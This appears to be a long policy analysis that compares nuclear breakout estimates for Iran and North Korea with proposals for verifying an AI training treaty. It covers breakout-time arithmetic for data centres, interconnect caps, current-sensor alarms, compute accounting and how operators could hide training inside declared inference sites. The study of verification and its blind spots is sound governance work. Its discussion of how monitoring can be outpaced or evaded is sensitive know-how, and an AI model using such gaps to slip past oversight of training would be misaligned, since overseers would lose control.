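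Crisis Group assumed that Iran would want enough enriched uranium for at least two bombs, one of them for a test, which would double the breakout time. FPRI thought that even three bombs might be a gamble. Two would be enough only if the test worked, and FPRI counted North Korea's first two tests as failures.

The choice of unit matters far more when a state has little enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's 2020 estimates and the 2025 version by Lincy and Milhollin give minimum breakout times at Iran's known plants. The 2025 time for a first weapon is the enrichment work they assume one weapon requires, divided by the plants' daily capacity.

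| Date | First weapon | Five weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2.3 months | 3.5 years |
| May 2025 | less than a day | about a week |

In 2020, an analyst who looked only at the first weapon would have thought Iran much closer to a useful arsenal than it was. By 2025, the extra time needed to produce enough material for an arsenal was no longer a good reason for calm, because it was only a few days, and even five weapons' worth might have taken less time than governments needed to respond.

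One weapon's worth of uranium can also matter before a state has tested a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes a strategy of "deterrence by doubt", in which an adversary holds back because it can't rule out that the state has a bomb. A government that knew enough uranium for one weapon had disappeared might hesitate to attack, even if it thought the state would prefer to have enough for five.

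### Declared plants and secret sites

Breakout estimates cover plants that outsiders know about, but US intelligence agencies judged in their 2007 estimate that Iran "probably would use covert facilities" to make uranium for a weapon. The agencies had moderate confidence in this, meaning their information was plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was unclear by October 2026 whether this was still the American view. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is secretly producing weapons material.

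The historical record also suggests that secret sites are the more likely route to a bomb. Crisis Group lists North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania as countries that chose the covert route, with varying success. Such programmes have often surprised outsiders, as Olli Heinonen noted in a 2015 analysis for the Washington Institute. The Soviet Union's centrifuge programme went undetected for years despite a huge intelligence effort, and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant also came as a surprise. Good monitoring of declared plants gives a state another reason to avoid them. In March 2013 the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told senators that Iran could not divert safeguarded material and make enough for a weapon before somebody discovered it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

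Limits on declared plants still help against a sneak-out, because a secret site needs uranium. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that using some of Iran's declared stock, enriched to 20% or 60%, would cut the time a secret site needs to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a first weapon from months to days or weeks. A small declared stockpile therefore slows both a sneak-out and a breakout at declared plants. Limiting the number of declared centrifuges does less against a sneak-out, since a state could build others elsewhere.

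Measures that lengthen breakout time could sometimes make a sneak-out harder to detect. Alan Kuperman, for example, wanted Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges. The Brookings commentary objected that Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements, and that inspectors would find it harder to spot secret production alongside the legitimate kind. If the spares were kept in monitored storage, any new production of these machines would look suspicious. If a covert programme is the greater danger, as the commentary held, it makes sense to accept a somewhat shorter breakout time for a better chance of finding secret plants.

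### Has any state tried it?

Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever illicitly diverted nuclear material and dashed for a weapon. They think this is probably because the state would risk exposure before it succeeded, break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, become an international pariah and invite an attack on the sites it was using.

North Korea is the hardest case for this claim. From 1994 it kept its reactor at Yongbyon shut down, and the IAEA monitored the reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods. The rods contained enough plutonium, the other main bomb material, for several weapons. In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It then separated the plutonium from the rods and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

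Whether this was a breakout depends on the definition. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) distinguishes a legal breakout, in which a state abandons its treaty commitments, from a technical one, in which it acquires a weapons capability before anyone can stop it. North Korea openly abandoned its commitments. It also came close to a technical breakout, because it took material that inspectors had been watching and turned it into weapons. Nearly four years passed before the first test, but the episode is no guide to how long a breakout at an enrichment plant would take, because North Korea needed no centrifuges. The plutonium was already in the fuel and only had to be separated chemically.

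North Korea's case is better evidence about deterrence. The country accepted exposure and isolation, and nobody attacked it, partly because its artillery could have devastated Seoul. The consequences that Lincy and Milhollin describe can discourage a dash for a bomb, but they will not stop a government that expects to survive them.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The Gulf War ended the effort before Iraq had diverted any of the fuel. No state is known to have completed a dash for a bomb using a declared centrifuge plant, but Iraq's attempt makes it too strong to say that "no country has ever chosen" such a dash.

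The record is also thin, because few states without nuclear weapons have had both a centrifuge plant and a strong motive to build a bomb. It offers only limited reassurance about Iran now, because Iran has less to lose from exposure than it did before June 2025. It has already suffered attacks on its plants and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. But it still has reason to fear another attack if anyone sees it resume enrichment.

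### Which decisions it can inform

Breakout time is most useful for setting limits on declared plants, deciding how closely to inspect them, and judging whether governments could respond before a state had enough enriched uranium for its first weapon. It is less useful for deciding how much extra time is worth seeking. Crisis Group saw little practical difference between six, twelve and twenty-four months, because the United States could launch air strikes within days. FPRI, which was much more hostile to the Iran deal, also thought a few weeks would be enough for strikes. It suggested that a short breakout time might even deter Iran better, since Iran would expect an immediate attack instead of a long negotiation.

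In both arguments, force is the main response. Albright argued that force would be the only option if breakout time were short, and a longer time at least gives sanctions and diplomacy a chance. FPRI doubted that diplomacy could work once a breakout had begun. Iran's halt in 2003 suggests that pressure can change its course, although it stopped well before it could have made a weapon's worth of uranium. Extra time is therefore most useful when it allows a response that governments could not otherwise attempt. Extending breakout time from two months to a year might do that, but extending it from one year to two would probably add much less.

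Breakout time cannot show whether a state has decided to build a bomb, when it would have a usable one, or whether it has a secret plant. Governments need other evidence for those questions, including intelligence on weapon design and on the state's leaders. A short breakout time makes waiting for this evidence risky, so it matters greatly in any decision to use force. But Iran's had been weeks or less since 2022, so it was not by itself a reason to attack in June 2025 rather than two years earlier, or not at all.

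## How fast could a declared AI data centre start a prohibited training run?

A large data centre declared for inference could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues within hours of starting a training run. Matching the largest training run on public record would take about ten days to five months, depending on the number of chips. These times assume the operator already has everything else a large run needs, and many operators do not.

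### The same chips for two kinds of work

Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and AI chips contain circuits designed to do this quickly. Some chips suit one job better than the other, but many of those now answering users' questions could also train a model. Declaring a site for inference therefore states the owner's intended use without showing whether the hardware could also be used for training.

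Data centres also change hands and uses for ordinary business reasons. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, as a training site. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, now lists xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, as the site's owner and Anthropic, a rival developer, as its user.

Outsiders can seldom tell how a company divides its chips between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use, but each covers research, training and inference together. Inspectors would have to determine the split themselves.

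### What a large run needs besides chips

A training run also needs data, software, skilled staff and a fast network. Producing good training data and reliable software takes a lot of work, but an operator could do most of it, including testing, at a site inspectors aren't monitoring, well before the switch, and then copy the files to the data centre.

Skilled people are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. More people could probably repeat a known method than invent a better one, but keeping 100,000 chips working on one job for months also takes specialised skill.

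A site's network could affect how soon it can start a large training run. Chips training a model have to keep exchanging results, while those answering users' questions (inference) can work in much smaller groups. With 2025 methods, training needed far more bandwidth than inference, which is why some proposals would cap network speeds at declared sites. The operator of a site with a slow network might have to install new cables and switches before starting a large run.

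Preparation time therefore depends on who runs the site. A leading AI developer already has the data, software and staff, and probably a suitable network at its larger sites. A company that only rents out chips may have only the network. Such companies matter because the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI used about 10 to 15%.

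Even at the largest sites, the chips and the training expertise often belong to different companies. For example, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses. A government that had decided to break an agreement could order the two kinds of company to work together. A lack of expertise would therefore delay a cloud company acting alone much more than it would delay the United States or China, which have both kinds of company.

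As with a centrifuge plant, a full estimate adds preparation time to the time the work itself takes, which is easier to calculate.

### How long the training takes

The calculation divides the size of the job by the speed of the site, just as an enrichment estimate divides separative work by a plant's capacity:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

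An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second using 16-bit numbers, a common precision in training. It rarely sustains that speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The following examples assume that a run achieves 40% of the chips' full speed.

At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 4×10^19 FLOP per second and would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

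The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in 2025), used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the treaty limit. The same site would need about 145 days for a run of that size.

| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
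| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14.5 days |
| 1,500,000 | 28 minutes | 9.6 days |

The bottom row represents a data centre the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which was the largest known AI data centre in November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, separately compared the computing capacity of the largest site in December 2025 with the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI's figures are about 370,000 H100-equivalents for the site and 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. With these figures, the formula gives about 18 runs a month, close to Lee's figure of more than 20.

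An operator could start a prohibited training run using only part of a site. At a site with a million chips, a run on 100,000 of them could pass the treaty limit in seven hours while the other 900,000 kept serving users. Customers might notice slower answers, or they might notice no change.

The figure for the largest run is less certain than the arithmetic, because developers now publish little about their training and Epoch AI often has to estimate the totals. For Grok 4's predecessor, it could use xAI's statements about hardware and training time. For some other models, it had only their scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tested that method on models with known training totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

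Developers have also probably carried out larger runs since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to 2.5×10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take about two years on 100,000 chips and about seven weeks on Colossus 2.

Data centres are growing quickly too, but not quite as fast. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a little more than tripling each year. If both trends continue, a violator with the largest site would need more time each year to match the latest models, but less time to pass a fixed limit such as 10^24 FLOP.

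### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone planning a run in this range would have to report it in advance and submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

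A third limit covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it would ban training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they think models trained with less would not be dangerous with 2025 methods. That is about a third of the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They wanted a margin for error because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it.

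Passing the limit in seven hours would therefore break the treaty without necessarily producing a dangerous model. That makes the limit more like the 3.67% cap on enrichment in the Iran deal than like the IAEA's significant quantity. The time needed to match the largest training runs is a better measure of the danger, although nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take.

The treaty needs its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities because a ban on large training runs would be hard to enforce if anyone could own thousands of unmonitored chips. Owners could not avoid the limit by spreading chips across buildings linked by fast connections, because the treaty would count them as one group.

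Sixteen H100s running at 50% of their full speed perform about 7.9×10^15 FLOP per second, so they would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. They describe their assumptions as "realistic but optimistic", so two years is close to a minimum.

| Treaty limit | What it applies to | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 8-bit |
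|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring of new runs | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | ban on further training of existing models | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | ban on new runs | 4 years | 2 years |

The hardware limit is therefore much better at preventing large new runs than at preventing people from modifying existing models. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the 10^23 limit in less than half a year. Starting from an existing model is similar to starting a breakout with enriched uranium, because someone else has already done most of the training or enrichment.

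Slightly larger secret sites would be a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. By the formula, 1,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in a month, and 100 chips could pass it in under ten months. But even 1,000 chips would need decades to match Grok 4's training, so a violator with that aim would need either a declared site or a secret one large enough that agencies could find it.

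The hardware limit gives no protection at a declared site, because the treaty would let the owner keep as many chips as inspectors can monitor. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours. That would be too slow to stop a site with 100,000 chips, which could pass the training limit in seven hours, so the treaty would have to rely on monitoring already in place when the run began.

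### Using an existing site or building a new one

Building a large data centre takes months or years. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report that xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. According to Epoch AI's records, it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned time for a site that draws a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, was 12 months.

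Actual construction can take longer than that, as Colossus 2 suggests. Epoch AI's records of the site begin in late February 2025, when it had no computing capacity. In April 2026, more than 13 months later, it had 560,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a third of its November capacity. Even in November, its computing equipment could draw only about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling needs additional power, so the whole site may have passed a gigawatt by then, but probably well after the first 12 months. Epoch AI now says that gigawatt sites can be built in about two years.

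The time saved by using an existing site depends on the size of the run. The table below compares a working site of 100,000 H100-equivalents with a new one built as fast as Colossus 1. It leaves out the preparation of data, software and staff, which a state could do during construction.

| Training run | Existing site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 4 months |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 9 months |

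For the smaller run, construction takes up nearly all of the time, and a violator with a working site avoids it. For the larger run, an existing site saves a little under half the time, because the training itself takes months. An existing site with a million chips would save far more. It could finish the larger run in about two weeks, but building a site of that size would probably take more than a year.

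Construction is also easier to see than a change of use. Epoch AI follows large American sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Unless it has better information, it assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, during which workers install the chips and connect the network. A builder in a hurry can be much faster, as Colossus 1 was, but outsiders would usually still have some months to notice a large new site.

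Finke uses the four-month figure to recommend how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a site for them. With four months' notice, the members could leave and resume their own work before the site was ready. That notice period would be too long if the outsider already had a working data centre, because it could start training long before the period ended.

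Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the period from when a group starts trying to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to when it succeeds. They considered a much more drastic way to gain time, which was for governments to dismantle the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more, they think, to build what it needed. They decided against dismantling because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they think inspectors could verify how the chips were being used. Their treaty would instead allow limits on annual chip production, so that no country could build up a large surplus before leaving the treaty.

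### What the formula leaves out

Training time covers a single successful run, but developers do a lot of work before they start one. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes how leading companies use large amounts of computing for experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers want to be sure of their method before committing to a long and expensive run.

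A violator would need fewer experiments if it copied a method that already worked. It might also run some experiments before breaking out. Under the draft treaty, training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, although separate rules would ban research into better training methods. But small tests do not always show whether a method will work at full scale, so a violator that skipped larger tests would risk wasting its main run.

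Runs can also fail. Developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, so a broken chip might set them back only a few hours. A mistake in the data or the method can waste much more time if nobody notices it for weeks. If a developer had to start again halfway through a 145-day run, the job would take more than seven months in total. Failure matters less for a seven-hour run, which the developer could repeat the same day.

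After the main stage of training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, solve problems or carry out tasks. This post-training takes more computing and often several attempts, and the formula accounts for it only if the FLOP total includes it. An estimate based only on the main stage would therefore understate the time a violator would need to produce a finished, useful system.

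Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, if 100,000 chips take 145 days to train a model today, they would take about 48 days to train an equally capable one a year from now and 16 days in two years. After a little under six years, developers could match a 5×10^26 FLOP run with only 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty limit would no longer prevent them from training such a model.

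Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimated that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A violator with a similar discovery could finish training much sooner than others expected, and they might not learn of the discovery until then. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, though they acknowledge that doing so is controversial.

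The amount of computing used in training is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. According to the Transformer article, assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than the smaller models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some people suspected Grok 4 lacked their algorithmic improvements. A violator that matched the largest run might therefore get a disappointing model, and one with better methods might need far less time than the formula gives.

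## Can network limits and inspections give earlier warning?

At a declared site with 100,000 chips, a training run could exceed the draft treaty's limit in seven hours, possibly before any inspectors arrived. An agreement could help inspectors notice a change of use sooner, as the online enrichment monitor at Natanz did for changes in enrichment. It could also slow the change itself, as the 2015 Iran deal did by limiting centrifuges and stored LEU. Researchers have proposed measures of both kinds for data centres and built small prototypes of some, but in late 2026 the technical measures were not ready for rival governments to rely on.

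### Why a slow network hinders training

The main proposal for slowing the change is an interconnect limit, a cap on data traffic between groups of AI chips. It relies on the fact that chips work together differently in training than in inference.

To train a large model, a developer runs many copies of it on separate groups of chips and gives each copy different data. Each copy calculates how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should change. The groups then exchange and combine these changes so that every copy begins the next step with the same parameters. A long run repeats this exchange many thousands of times. Copies that serve users have no such results to combine, because each one answers questions independently of the others.

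Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes to the parameters comes to about 1.34 terabytes, which each group of chips would have to send and receive at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages more than 200 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions would need only about 1.4 megabytes a second (MB/s). These rough estimates put training traffic at around 100,000 times inference traffic.

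An agreement could therefore divide a site's chips into groups and cap the traffic between groups, while leaving connections within each group fast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 chips whose outside connections can carry text but not training updates. At a cap of 10 MB/s, about seven times what the 72 chips need for inference, one exchange of 1.34 terabytes would take a day and a half.

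Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest more cautiously that a reasonable cap might slow training a hundredfold. Even that slowdown would stretch the seven-hour run to about a month, and the 145-day run that matches the largest on record to 40 years. The delay would also depend on how quickly an operator could replace the restricted network equipment, as the delay from storing Iran's spare centrifuges depended on how quickly Iran could install them.

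The size of the groups is a compromise, because a group has to be big enough to run the largest model the site serves, but the cap does not restrict training inside a group. Companies often spread one model over dozens of chips. By the formula in the previous section, 128 H100s on their own would take about seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about three weeks to reach the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models. Like the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips, an interconnect limit is therefore better at preventing large new runs than at preventing changes to existing models.

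### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two nodes (separate computers in a cluster), each with two A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. They trained language models across both nodes, then used the nodes to generate text, images and short videos, and measured the traffic between the nodes.

Training averaged about 1 gigabyte a second in one measurement and 2 to 3 in another. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less than the lower training figure. Image generation came closest to a problem, peaking near 700 kilobytes a second when users requested one image every two seconds. Video took longer to generate, so its bursts of traffic were further apart.

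All three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose as the cap for their equipment. They conclude that a hard limit at that level would prevent a prohibited training run from finishing in a reasonable time. However, they estimate that 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would slightly exceed it, and a busier image service might too. They suggest fitting the cap to the work a site does, so inspectors and operators would have to negotiate it.

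Loading a model onto the chips also broke the cap, although it is a normal part of inference. A large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and at 1 MB/s a 500-gigabyte model would take nearly six days to load. Inspectors could allow rare bursts, judge total traffic over a longer period, or have operators load models through an inspected server. The direction of traffic should help inspectors tell loading from training, because loading sends data in only one direction and training sends it both ways.

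The experiment was very small compared with a site of 100,000 chips. It used four older chips on ordinary network cables, and each model fitted on one or two of them. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, whereas a real agreement would need equipment that both sides trusted. Training methods that need less communication could weaken the cap. The results are good evidence of a large gap between ordinary training and inference, but the size of the gap could be quite different at a busy commercial site.

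### Noticing a change of use

The same network readings could trigger an alarm. If a site normally sends a few hundred kilobytes a second between groups, a sustained thousandfold rise would stand out.

Electrical current is another signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Software learned the chip's normal pattern while it was idle or doing inference, then flagged anything that looked different. In the test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. By comparison, inspectors at Fordow in 2023 took five days to discover the changed cascades.

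Kimpson's test used one chip and a model about 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the site's permitted work. When the recording left out idle periods, the alarm stayed on almost constantly while the chip was idle.

False alarms would be a bigger problem at full scale. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips and a probe on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of probes at once, but the test used only one chip, so it can't show how well that would work.

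Fast detection alone is of limited use. If a prohibited run takes seven hours, an alarm after three seconds still leaves governments less than seven hours to respond. If an interconnect limit stretched the run to a month, the same alarm would give them nearly a month. Governments would lose much of that time if an agreement relied on the limit alone and inspectors were slow to notice the run.

### Checking what operators declare

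Inspectors would also need to know which chips a site has and what the operator says the chips have been used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes several checks that together could provide this information.

The simplest measure is to count and track the chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. A declared site could then not easily gain or lose thousands of chips without inspectors noticing. The first count would be hard because the chips are already widely scattered. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to particular sites,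 though it was looking just for large ones.

Governments already have a reason to track chips, since the United States restricts their export to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to run location software and accept on-site checks. Nvidia has not given a start date, and the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). That may be enough to show which country a chip is in, but not whether it is training a model.

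Baker and colleagues also propose checking a data centre's design, as the IAEA checks a plant's, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

Inspectors could find out how the chips are being used by adding up the computing time, a method called compute accounting. The operator declares every large job, and inspectors check whether the declared jobs explain all the work the chips could have done. Sensors independently estimate that work, for example from the power the chips draw. If too little time is left over for a prohibited run, the operator cannot have carried one out.

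How well this works depends on the size of the run. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed in the previous section, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's work. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 350 million chip-hours, so inspectors would detect it even with rough accounts. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that outside sensors leave significant margins of error.

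The accounts are useful only if the declarations are true. Inspectors could test the declarations by re-running random segments of the declared work on chips they trust and checking that the results approximately match. If 5% of the segments were false and re-running always exposed a false one, checking 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. In practice a match is not conclusive, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for false data and code among the unsolved problems.

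Auditing declarations gives early warning only of long runs. A monthly audit could catch a 145-day run with about four months left, but it might not discover a seven-hour run until weeks after it finished. The IAEA's goal of checking low-enriched uranium yearly had the same weakness in Iran. For short runs, inspectors would need continuous monitoring or a cap that made the runs longer.

### What operators would have to reveal

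Fully checking declared work would involve a company's most valuable secrets, including its models, training data and code. Governments may also use the same data centres for military or intelligence work. A state may therefore believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

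The simpler measures reveal less. Checking interconnect limits requires only the amount and timing of traffic, although even that could reveal something about the models a site runs. Counting chips reveals where they are, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Some governments might find that precedent less reassuring after the attacks on Iran's declared plants.

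Network taps, devices that copy some or all of the data passing between chips, could reveal much more. They are useful only if the data is unencrypted or inspectors can decrypt it, which can conflict with the site's own security. The operator would also have to be sure that the taps were not built for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the same simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of the devices.

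Harack and colleagues propose checking the data without letting the other side see it. A device at the site would record a short digital fingerprint of the data from each job. Later, the operator would submit the full data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprint, check whether the job had followed the rules, and release only the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, has a similar plan in which computers with no outside connection check random samples of the recorded evidence.

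These arrangements would greatly reduce what inspectors learn, but each side would have to trust the neutral site with material the other would strongly want to steal. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing equipment needed to re-run work "a tall order".

### How ready the measures are

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments could immediately send inspectors to count chips and install cameras if operators let them in, but that most other methods needed years of research first.

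Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think developers might design, build and deploy separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and produce enough of them to matter. The whole verification system would take longer than the monitoring devices because it also needs a neutral data centre, trained inspectors and agreed rules.

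Other experts' estimates for verification hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The estimates are uncertain partly because few people have tried to develop it. Baker and colleagues identified only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main types of device. They also note that monitoring every chip could require millions of sensors.

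Since then, engineers have begun to build and test some of the equipment. Amodo, an engineering company, has prototyped network taps and traffic caps for small groups of chips, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. When Amodo wrote *Network Traffic Hashing*, its engineers were still working out which parts of the traffic to fingerprint. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for a device that would record everything entering or leaving a cluster.

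| Measure | Main purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | keep track of hardware | available, if operators allow access |
| Location software | keep track of hardware | exists, but shows only an approximate location |
| Interconnect limits | slow a change of use | small prototypes |
| Network taps | detect a change of use | prototypes |
| Current sensors | detect a change of use | tested on one chip |
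| Inspecting site design | find undeclared chips | routine at nuclear plants, proposed for data centres |
| Compute accounting | find undeclared work | proposal |
| Re-running samples | test declarations | proposal for use between states |
| Neutral data centre | protect secrets during checks | proposal |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on network traffic and three include re-running declared work. Of these measures, on-site inspectors are the closest to being ready. But an inspector walking through a data centre cannot tell by looking at the chips whether they are training a model or serving users.

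Inspectors could learn more from staff through whistleblower programmes and interviews, which Baker and colleagues think could begin with relatively little preparation because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, for example. How well these programmes would work is unclear, since a government could limit a secret project to a small, loyal group. They might also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people need to know about a project.

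If governments wanted to stop large training runs before the monitoring equipment was ready, they could switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubt, with inspectors checking that the chips stay off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a LessWrong post by a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better monitoring tools would allow them to reopen. A shutdown would be much easier to check than a ban on training alone, because any computing would be a violation, but users would lose every permitted service the site provided.

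## How much breakout time would an AI agreement need?

The September 2026 proposal on LessWrong would use breakout time to set limits on AI, instead of freezing AI at its current level or capping the chips in any one project. Breakout time here is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones. The limit would be lowered until the estimated breakout time was at least two to three years.

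The essay counts a model as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. It estimates that slow-moving institutions need about a year to react, a figure it calls somewhat arbitrary. The rest of the target is a margin for error. If governments aim for three years of breakout time and the actual figure turns out to be one, they still have the year they need, whereas aiming for one year could leave them with only four months.

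In September 2026 the author thought AI was only one to two years from full self-improvement, so freezing it at that level would probably have missed the target. The essay suggests deleting at least GPT-6 and Mythos/Fable 5.1, then among the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a violator could still start from the best models that anyone can download, which the essay estimates are six to eight months behind the leading ones. On these figures, deleting every model more capable than those would give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the breakout time, since a violator with fewer chips advances more slowly from any starting point.

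The limit could also change after the agreement began. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the body in charge could order developers to delete the best permitted model. If someone released a model above the limit, the body could reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold. The Iran deal's limits were fixed, so they would have provided less breakout time once Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

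### Is enrichment really linear?

The essay argues that AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment because a developer can use a better model to help build the next one faster. Having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not help a state make the other half any faster.

The contrast holds for the machines, since a centrifuge does the same amount of separative work each day however much enriched uranium the state already has. But breakout time does depend on that stock, because part of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium has already been done in producing LEU. In Iran Watch's example, starting from uranium at 60% instead of natural uranium cut the time by 97% with the same centrifuges.

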